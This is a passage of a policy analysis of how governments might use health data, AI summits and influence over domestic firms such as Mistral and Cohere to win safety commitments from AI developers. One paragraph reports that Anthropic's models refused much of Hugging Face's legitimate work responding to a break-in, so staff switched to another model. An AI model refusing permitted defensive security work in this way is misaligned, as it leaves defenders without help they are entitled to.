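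The £9.6 billion covers operational savings, better outcomes for patients and wider economic benefits, according to Digital Health's *NHS data worth £9.6bn per year, says Ernst & Young* (2019). DataIQ's *AI could unlock 10bn NHS data treasure trove* divides the total into as much as £5 billion a year for the dataset and £4.6 billion in further benefits. A developer would pay little of this sum. If a hospital learns from its records how to send patients home a day earlier, it saves money and its patients are happier, but OpenAI earns nothing. The NHS could also get many of these benefits through its own researchers.

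The relevant figure for bargaining is *V* − *N*, the extra profit a company would make by using NHS records instead of the next-best source. EY didn't estimate that, and its study predates the chatbots that now dominate the industry.

### What companies and the NHS got from earlier deals

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind, which Google already owned, used them for Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. The hospital got the app free for the first years. The records included details of drug overdoses, abortions and HIV status, according to techyes' *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal*. DeepMind and the hospital argued that patients had given implied consent, because the app supported their direct care.

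In July 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the hospital had broken data protection law, partly because it hadn't properly told patients how it would use their data. She required it to sign an undertaking to put this right, but didn't fine it, and doctors went on using Streams. Her finding was against the hospital, as the data's controller. DeepMind had meanwhile made deals with other hospitals. So a hospital that releases records carries a legal risk that its corporate partner may escape. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Realising patient and NHS benefits from health and care data* (2020) recommends that partners in such deals share risks as well as benefits, including responsibility for risks that emerge after they sign.

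The NHS is the one paying in its contract with Palantir, an American data company that is not a frontier developer. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to provide the Federated Data Platform, software that connects records across hospitals to help with tasks such as scheduling operations. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS organisations remain the data controllers, and Palantir is supposed to handle the data only on their instructions.

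Palantir's NHS contract had a break clause for March 2027, and two parliamentary committees wanted the government to use it. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. On that timetable, the government would have had to start by September 2025 to have a new contract ready for the break. Without one, a threat to leave was hard to believe. Palantir responded to the extension by saying it would invest more in the UK.

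MPs have also asked whether Palantir used its early pandemic work to buy its way into the NHS. Its UK head, Louis Mosley, told a parliamentary committee that he strongly rejected that criticism. Whatever Palantir intended, officials should treat free or cheap software as part of the terms of a data deal, because a hospital that comes to depend on it will be in a weaker bargaining position later.

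### Why Foresight stopped

The Foresight project had most of the protections that critics of the DeepMind deal wanted. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained the project's AI model inside NHS England's secure environment. Amazon and the data company Databricks supplied the computing power but couldn't see the records or the model.

The project led to a dispute over permission to use some of its data, which GPs had shared for Covid-19 research. In June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it about the AI training, and asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement, but it paused the project while its data protection officer investigated. More than a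 year later, medConfidential reported that NHS England's website still described the project as paused. In August 2026 the researchers published a paper, which medConfidential says contains no results from the model because they hadn't asked for any to be checked before the pause.

NHS England controlled the environment and supported the project, but doctors' objections stopped it. A company that saw this would value an offer of records less because the government might not be able to deliver them, just as it would value a grid connection less if it might come late.

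In 2026 ministers issued a formal direction that allows researchers to reuse the pandemic data for other purposes, according to medConfidential, which regards this as breaking the original promise.

### The new British institutions

The government set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in 2025 to give approved researchers a single place to apply for NHS data. The government-owned company has up to £600 million from the state and the Wellcome charity, and NHS England promised its first services by the end of 2026. On 6 December, HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven projects, according to its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records, and another will compare children's treatment across fourteen hospitals.

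The average grant is about £650,000, and much of the work is finding out how to connect data at all. The service may eventually give Britain one organisation that can set terms for companies, but it doesn't yet have a complete national dataset to offer them.

The National Data Library, which Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, is a broader plan to make data from across the public sector easier to use. In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended finding at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers and companies. Officials should decide on any safety conditions before opening these datasets, because they can't easily add conditions to data that companies have already downloaded.

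### The European alternative from 2029

The EU is building a much larger rival. Its European Health Data Space regulation will make the records of about 450 million residents available for research, commercial products and AI training by March 2029, as Graziul and Danton explain in *The Commodification of Sensitive Open Data*. Residents are included unless they opt out, and they can't currently allow academic research while refusing commercial use.

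National bodies will issue permits to applicants who meet the regulation's conditions, for fees that reflect the cost of providing the data. This is convenient for researchers but gives governments little to bargain with. If Google met the conditions but refused an extra safety term, a French official couldn't easily deny it a permit. The scheme will also weaken Britain's position, because a company that dislikes British terms will have another large source of records.

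In *When Should Nations Sell Their Data?* (October 2025), Leicht explains why such competition matters. He writes about data from banks, consultancies and other service firms, such as recordings of skilled employees at work, which could help developers train AI agents to do the same jobs. If one firm sells, similar data from its competitors may lose most of its value. He therefore wants governments to coordinate sales and invest the proceeds in the economy that AI disrupts.

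A country can also sell its health records at the wrong time. Developers will pay little if they haven't yet run short of such data, but if the country waits too long, they may have bought from another country or found a method that doesn't need the data. Leicht presents all this as a speculative argument about one possible path for AI, and says general models might become good enough without specialised data.

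Hospitals produce new records every day, so the NHS will still have something to offer in 2035, whereas a recording of an accountant's work may be useless once AI can do accounts. Britain therefore has less reason to hurry a sale of health records through before March 2029, although Leicht's point about competitors applies to them too. Leicht also wants governments to stop treating extensive privacy as sacrosanct. This is harder to justify for a patient's abortion or HIV test than for a bank's spreadsheets, and a hurried sale could make patients less willing to share anything afterwards.

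### Whether access could buy safety terms

The DeepMind deal brought the NHS a free app, and the Foresight partners contributed computing power. The NHS did not obtain a safety term covering a general-purpose model in either deal or in the Palantir contract. The closest was Foresight's rule that the model must stay inside the NHS environment, which protects patients but doesn't affect what Meta or OpenAI releases.

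The law makes it difficult to trade health records directly for safety commitments. A hospital must have a medical or research purpose that justifies releasing records, and a developer's agreement to submit its next chatbot to the AI Security Institute wouldn't make an unlawful release lawful. The Health Data Research Service might instead make safety a condition of commercial access. It already has reason to ask whether a company can protect sensitive data, and it could also require secure model weights, prompt incident reports and independent tests of the model's medical advice. If the company uses the same model for all its customers, people outside Britain would also benefit from any improvement.

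What the health service can ask for is limited by how much more its records would earn a developer than the next best alternative. Suppose NHS access would add £25 million to a developer's profits from a medical product, and Danish or American records would add £15 million. The developer would then accept terms costing up to £10 million, which might cover incident reports and some extra security. It would refuse a three-week delay to its main model if that cost £30 million.

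Health ministers also have little reason to use health records to bargain for general AI safety. Their department wants treatments, shorter waiting lists and investment in medical research, and it would take the blame if patients felt betrayed. Its interests overlap most with those of AI safety officials on biological weapons, because the health service would have to treat the victims. If the government wants to use health data to bargain for safety, the department responsible for AI will probably have to offer the health department something in return, such as money for linking records.

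Patients can withdraw too. In July 2026 NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data, as Stan (2026) reports in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*. In September Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving people to opt out of data sharing, with about 60,000 more doing so in four months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. That is only about 0.1 percent of England's population. But the records are hard to replace mainly because they represent everyone, and they will stop doing so if some groups opt out more than others.

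## Winning public commitments at summits and making them hold

A government without a large market or spare electricity can still offer a developer public approval. A chief executive who speaks at a president's summit makes the company look responsible, and a competitor that stays away may have to explain why. In return, the host asks companies to sign a public promise.

Hosting a summit is a cheap way to win public commitments from AI developers. Ireland set aside €341,000 from its EU presidency budget for a one-day summit in October 2026, though two state agencies added undisclosed sums (Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*). But a host usually can't fine a company that breaks its commitments, so the main penalty is bad publicity.

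### Who controls each step

1. The host chooses the subject and writes a first draft.
2. It invites companies and decides who speaks. It needs famous names to get attention, so a chief executive can bargain over the draft before agreeing to come.
3. Companies and other governments ask for changes. Nobody has to sign, so a company the host badly wants can get a sentence softened.
4. Leaders and chief executives sign, and the host announces the result.
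5. The companies carry out their promises, or don't. By then another country may be preparing the next summit, and its government decides whether to check.

Developers can easily fail to keep the commitments they make at summits. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

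### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signers were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

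The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain which safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so;
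- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France.

The fourth promise resembles the strongest safety term, a halt at a stated danger level, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. Each company could also decide when outside testing was appropriate, withhold sensitive commercial information, and change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

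Signers also agreed to share details they couldn't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they had their headquarters. None of the sixteen was based in the UK, so the British government gained no clear claim to this information, even though it had co-hosted the summit.

Governments could have closed the largest gap by agreeing on thresholds themselves. At the same summit, 27 countries said they would develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call of November 2026 still included none.

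### Who kept the promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. All but Magic and Nvidia were among the original sixteen. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

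| When the company published a policy | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul announcement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Between Seoul and the Paris deadline | Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere |
| Draft by the deadline, final version six months late | xAI |
| None in METR's count by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

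Nine of the sixteen companies met the deadline, or ten if a draft counts. But a company could publish a policy that left out much of what it had promised. By METR's tally, only six had a policy with capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, similarly found just after the deadline that most signers, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Speakers at the Paris summit, including one from Cohere, also described companies' responses to such commitments as patchy, according to MLex.

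The policies were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say.

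Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against much older ones. But the technology's novelty doesn't explain the whole gap, because a company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study also judged documents rather than behaviour.

### Companies that loosened their policies

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company weakened a commitment because it learned something or because it wanted more freedom.

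Two leading developers openly loosened their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose policy had scored highest in the study two months earlier, dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

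The argument has some merit. But if each company's standards depend on what the others do, when one company weakens its standards, the others can justify doing the same. The Seoul commitments offered no protection against this, because companies could change their policies as long as they gave reasons.

### What Seoul caused

Such policies predate the Seoul summit. METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul announcement, so the approaching summit may have affected the timing, but the company would probably have published one anyway.

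The evidence is stronger for companies that started later. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI all published their first policies or drafts in early February 2025, just before the deadline. The EU was drafting its Code of Practice at the time, which gave some of them another reason to write a policy but doesn't explain why all six published in the same fortnight. The Seoul summit very likely sped up these documents and may have caused some of them. There is much less evidence that it changed how any company trained or released a model.

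### Hosts turn to investment

The Seoul promises fell due at a summit hosted by France, which had other priorities. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, moved the emphasis from safety to adoption. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that it was hard to find anything about safety in the final 799-word statement.

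Fifty-eight countries signed that statement (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). China was one of them, but the United States and the UK declined (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). US Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at the summit. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the UK risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on AI safety (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" (Tech.co, *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*), which suggests that at least one developer would have accepted a more ambitious agenda.

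France could have opened the meeting with a list of which companies had published their policies. But it was trying to attract investors, and Mistral, its national champion, had not published one.

| Meeting | What companies promised on safety | What else the host promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Testing before release | British leadership on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds, published policies and a halt in extreme cases | Innovation and inclusion |
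| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing comparable to Seoul | €109 billion of investment |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Investment and benefits for poorer countries |
| Dublin, October 2026 | No new promise reported | European competitiveness and start-ups |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms, and outside testing where appropriate | Wider adoption of AI |

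At India's AI Impact Summit, the United States and the UK both signed the declaration this time, and the Indian conglomerate Reliance promised to invest about $110 billion. The companies' promises could help people who use AI in languages that developers seldom test, but they didn't commit anyone to hold back a dangerous model.

Ireland held the Dublin summit outside the global series, as part of its EU presidency, to open what the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit* calls European AI Innovation Month. Carolan (2026) reports in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that attendance was by invitation only and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots. Several attendees told her they saw the summit mostly as national branding.

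Ireland was then chairing the negotiations on the digital omnibus, which several of these companies wanted to influence. It therefore had more to offer them than a chance to speak, but it used the summit to launch a declaration among governments. The signatories pledged to "reduce critical dependencies" on outside technology, and Italy and Spain did not sign. Kitson (2026), in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, points out that the Irish minister who signed it then introduced Microsoft's president as the main speaker. About 88 percent of Ireland's data-centre capacity is in very large facilities on nine sites, and the operators include Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Ireland will find it awkward to embarrass companies it depends on so heavily.

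EU leaders held their own first AI summit in Dublin the following month. The speakers were Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who often warns about the technology's dangers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron returned the focus to safety with a meeting at the Élysée Palace, which about 50 people joined, many by video. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. China and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement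 lacked means of enforcement.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could argue that it need do nothing new. On incident reports, the signers only recognise the value of better arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The text has no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

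The promise of mechanisms to shut models down is more useful, because it explicitly covers training and internal use. The EU's AI Act may not cover those stages, and the summer's break-ins happened during testing. But no one is responsible for checking that the mechanisms work.

Seven weeks earlier, 22 leaders and ministers had signed a much firmer "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. It demanded "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for evaluators to judge the risks, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Five of the six countries that first signed the Paris Call had backed it, but no company had. When the same governments wanted companies' signatures, they accepted the qualifier "where appropriate". An official may reasonably prefer a weak promise from a developer to a strong demand that none has accepted, but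 should then treat the promise as a starting point.

Copies of the Paris Call also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The Dutch list of signers, published a day after the meeting, also includes the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. A host that wants to hold companies to their commitments should publish one final text and keep a dated list of its signers.

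### When a developer wants approval

A developer values a government's approval most when it expects to need that government soon. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call while the European Commission was questioning them about the break-ins, so they had good reason to appear cooperative. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

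Approval from abroad matters less when a company's own government is indifferent or hostile. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord in September but stayed out of the Paris Call. Their reasons aren't public, and Meta had already refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Still, the comparison suggests that an invitation from Washington is harder to decline. Staying out is also less embarrassing when several large companies do it together.

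Even a developer that wants approval may sign a commitment it does not intend to keep. Suppose, using invented figures, that signing earns a company goodwill worth £10 million, keeping the promise would cost £30 million, and exposure for breaking it would cost £20 million. Breaking the promise is then cheaper than keeping it, even if exposure is certain. The company will therefore sign and break its word if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the promise is only to publish a document that costs £2 million to write, the company will keep it as long as it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10%.

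This is roughly what happened after the Seoul summit. Most companies published a policy, which was easy to do and to check. Promises to halt development would have been much harder to keep, and fewer companies made them clearly or left them unchanged.

### From public promise to law

The Seoul commitments may have mattered most as a model for legislation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a safety framework, and the Code, as quoted by METR, requires the framework's risk levels to be measurable. Mistral has signed the Code, so it must now give the EU a framework for its most capable models. METR had not found Mistral publishing one after Seoul. California's SB 53 makes a similar promise legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework.

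The earlier promises made these laws easier to pass, because companies that had already written safety policies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. But fining a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate SB 53. Lawmakers who copy a voluntary promise into law therefore need to set the minimum a policy must contain, as the Code does, because otherwise each company effectively decides what the law requires of it.

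The UK will have a chance to follow up the Paris Call when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Before inviting any chief executives, British officials could ask each company that signed in Paris to provide, by a fixed date, evidence that an outside evaluator has tested its shutdown mechanism and the name of the evaluator that will test its next model before release. They could publish the answers, including any refusals, and offer speaking slots only to companies that had replied in full. A host can use this leverage at every summit, but only if it is willing to deny a famous guest a speaking slot.

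## Using influence over companies and researchers based at home

A government can give orders to a company based on its own territory, whereas a summit host can only ask foreign companies for promises. The home government's courts have power over the company's directors, bank accounts and computers, and the company can't escape that power just by no longer selling in the country. The government is often also an investor and a customer, so it can offer funding and contracts as well.

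| Tool | How it could serve safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | Make directors keep safety records and open them to a public authority | Doesn't reach a parent company abroad |
| Subsidies and computing power | Pay in stages as the company meets safety terms | The company may find the money elsewhere |
| Public contracts | Buy only models that an outside body has tested | Ministries may need the product |
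| Shareholdings | Negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions | A small stake carries few votes |
| Vetoes over foreign takeovers | Approve a sale only if the buyer protects the models | Works only when somebody wants to buy |

The companies that most middle powers can influence with these tools are national champions such as Mistral and Cohere, which train large models but remain behind the frontier.

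### What France has given Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two researchers from Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has backed it since its first funding round. Mistral also used Leonardo, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Italy, while developing its first model. In February 2025 President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use the company's models.

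In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, some of it European public money, at a valuation of more than €21 billion in a round led by Samsung. One of the co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance, Luxembourg, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML and several American funds among the other investors.

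France wanted a European supplier that Washington couldn't switch off. None of this support appears to have come with a published safety condition.

### What Canada has given Cohere

In December 2024, Canada promised Cohere C$240 million for computing power, and in 2025 it signed a memorandum on using Cohere's products in the public service. It has also supported the company diplomatically. The British and Canadian prime ministers met Cohere's chief executive in Ottawa in June 2025, around the time the company signed a memorandum with the UK.

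The equity investment of October 2026, worth up to C$1.6 billion, is much larger. It brought the promises on jobs, computing and a Canadian head office described earlier. But McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, reports that the state corporation that negotiated the deal won't disclose its terms, so Canadians don't know how large the stake is or what influence comes with it. Cohere was seeking C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, so the full investment would probably buy about 4 percent of the company. A shareholder with a stake that small normally has little control unless it negotiates special rights.

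Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked what gap the government was filling when Canada has large pension funds and plenty of interested investors. If private investors would have supplied the same money on the same terms, Ottawa's offer was worth little to Cohere beyond the prestige, and Ottawa couldn't have used it to get Cohere to accept an expensive safety term.

Cohere will also gain a second home country, Germany, if regulators approve its merger with Aleph Alpha. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (CFi.CN, 2026). In its announcement, Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both Canada and Germany and offered "governance safeguards tied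 to digital sovereignty".

Germany can screen purchases of certain AI companies by buyers from outside the EU, so it may be able to attach conditions to the merger. Afterwards, two governments will have some leverage over Cohere, but the company will also be able to play them off against each other when it decides where to put jobs and computers. The governments could prevent this by agreeing on shared safety terms.

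### The companies' models and safety policies

| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Founders, Samsung, ASML, European and American funds, public investors | Founders, Schwarz Group, Nvidia, Canadian investors; Ottawa to join |
| Valuation in late 2026 | More than €21 billion | C$35.7 billion |
| Large model | Large 4: 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time | Command A (2025): 111 billion parameters |
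| Published safety policy | None in METR's count of December 2025 | Published in February 2025; scored 8 percent, the lowest of twelve |

Mistral's Large 4 is a serious product, but it scored 41 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 60.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A French ministry that lost access to an American model could switch to Large 4, but it would notice the weaker performance.

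Mistral did allow some outside testing. It opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. In between, it gave security specialists and "state authorities", which it didn't name, a version with weaker safeguards to test. Customers could already use the preview, but the tests came before Mistral published the weights, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them.

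Mistral says the final model refuses about 97 percent of malicious hacking requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to refuse less. Mistral also advertises how rarely Large 4 refuses legitimate security work. Such refusals can hinder defenders. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff had to switch to a Chinese open model in July after Anthropic's models refused much of the work of responding to the break-in. Still, a company that uses low refusal rates as a selling point has a commercial reason to resist stricter limits on what its models will do.

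Mistral's strongest safety duties come from the EU, whose Code of Practice it has signed. The Code requires a company to carry out a full risk-management process before releasing a model with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter containing this requirement "goes far beyond current industry practices". Mistral's Large 4 is probably above the EU's computing threshold for such models, and if so, the AI Office can ask the company for its risk assessment.

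### How Mistral influenced the AI Act

National champions can also use their governments. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to put binding duties on developers of foundation models (now called general-purpose models). That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. The paper proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. The disagreement stalled the negotiations a month before the deadline.

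Mistral had lobbied for this position. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, warned that the law could kill the company. Germany had Aleph Alpha to protect. The three governments had their own industrial reasons, and American companies were also lobbying, so Mistral was not solely responsible.

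The national champions got part of what they wanted. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it exempted most open models below that level from some paperwork. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence. Germany had also spent political capital protecting Aleph Alpha, which has since given up developing frontier models, according to CFi.CN.

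Mensch hasn't become keener on restraint, and Mistral has no plans to slow down. In July 2025 he signed an open letter from European executives asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that in September 2026 Mensch said the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors".

### Whether a government can discipline its champion

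A government has more tools to use against a national champion than against a foreign company like OpenAI, but it also has more to lose by using them. If France suspended Mistral's defence contract over a missed safety test, its armed forces would lose access to the company's technology and the president would have to explain why he had promoted the company. Mistral knows this, so it probably doubts that France would carry out such a threat.

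Canada is in a similar position. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, complains that the federal government is starting to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same companies. The value of the shares is probably the smallest part of the problem. If a safety delay cut Cohere's value by C$1 billion, a 4 percent stake would lose C$40 million, which a national budget can absorb. The political damage would be much greater. Canada has already lost the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says his job is to give such companies reasons not to leave. A strict safety order could look like a reason to go.

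Governments in other industries have restrained domestic companies even when they had a stake in those companies' success. In October 2016, France's nuclear safety authority ordered the electricity company EDF to shut five reactors early to test their steel, although the state owned most of EDF and needed the power. The authority was independent of the ministers who wanted EDF to succeed, and its engineers could judge the danger themselves.

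The European AI Office is the nearest equivalent for Mistral, but it belongs to the same Commission that set up the fund now invested in the company. An outside firm, EQT, manages the fund, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. France could help by having a public body test each Mistral model before the company publishes its weights, and by making this a condition of new defence contracts. Mistral already lets some authorities do such testing, so the condition would require little change. Its main benefit would be to prevent Mistral from stopping the tests when a launch was urgent.

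Canada pays Cohere in stages, so if the contract allows it, the government could make the next payment conditional on the Canadian AI Safety Institute having tested Cohere's newest model. Delaying a payment would be far easier than selling shares or cancelling a contract.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but Alphabet, in California, owns it, pays for its chips and decides what to release. If the UK controlled DeepMind, it would have much more influence over frontier AI than France gets from Mistral.

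The UK's main tool against foreign takeovers is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It works roughly like this:

1. A buyer that wants more than 25 percent of a company doing certain kinds of AI work must get the government's approval first.
2. Ministers can also examine other deals that might threaten national security, including purchases of technology without the company. They generally have up to five years after a deal to do so.
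3. They can then block the deal, unwind it or set conditions.

In 2022 UK ministers used their power over technology to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If Alphabet wanted to sell DeepMind, or bring in a foreign state fund as a large shareholder, ministers could demand that the new owner keep model weights secure. They might also be able to demand continued testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), because its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons concerns national security. This power gives ministers more room to set safety terms than competition law does.

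But the Act applies only to deals from November 2020 onwards, so it doesn't cover the 2014 sale. The government probably couldn't have blocked the sale under the rules in force in 2014 either, because DeepMind had almost no revenue and would have failed the size tests for a merger review. Unwinding the sale now would also be impractical. Google merged DeepMind with its own Google Brain team in 2023, and the combined group trains its Gemini models on Google's chips with Google's money. If DeepMind were separated from Alphabet, it would have excellent researchers but lack the computing power to train a frontier model.

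The Act doesn't cover ordinary business decisions. If Google moved a project from London to California, it probably wouldn't be acquiring anything, because it already controls the work. Parliament could instead pass a law requiring any company that develops frontier models in Britain to let AISI test them. This would bind DeepMind more firmly than its existing memorandum with the government. Google could respond by moving the work abroad, but it would lose staff who didn't want to leave London.

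### Talent as a lever

The leverage a government gains from researchers based at home depends on how many there are and how easily a company could replace them. Published figures are rough and measure different things.

| City | Approximate size of a leading employer or institute |
|---|---|
| London | Google DeepMind: about 2,000 staff in the UK, not all of them researchers |
| Paris | Mistral: about 300 in its science team, some of them probably elsewhere |
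| Zurich | Google: about 5,000 staff, mostly engineers working on many products |
| Toronto | Vector Institute: several hundred researchers, including students |
| Montreal | Mila: more than 1,400 researchers, including students |

Franzen gives the figure for Mistral, whose science team has grown from three people.

A government can use visas, university funding and employment law to build such a workforce, but it can't easily withhold it from a developer. A democracy won't forbid a computer scientist from taking a job in San Francisco, and if it refuses visas to a developer's recruits, the developer can hire them elsewhere. The host also has little control over which developer employs the researchers. In late 2024, OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind to open an office in Zurich, and by the following summer Meta had hired all three.

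Canada was the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, in 2017, and its universities did much of the research that led to today's models. Yet American companies have made most of the money from that research, largely by buying Canadian ventures and recruiting Canadian-trained researchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Google bought the Toronto start-up of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in 2013, and one of those students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Funding universities gives a government no built-in way to ask for anything in return, because graduates take the benefit with them when they leave.

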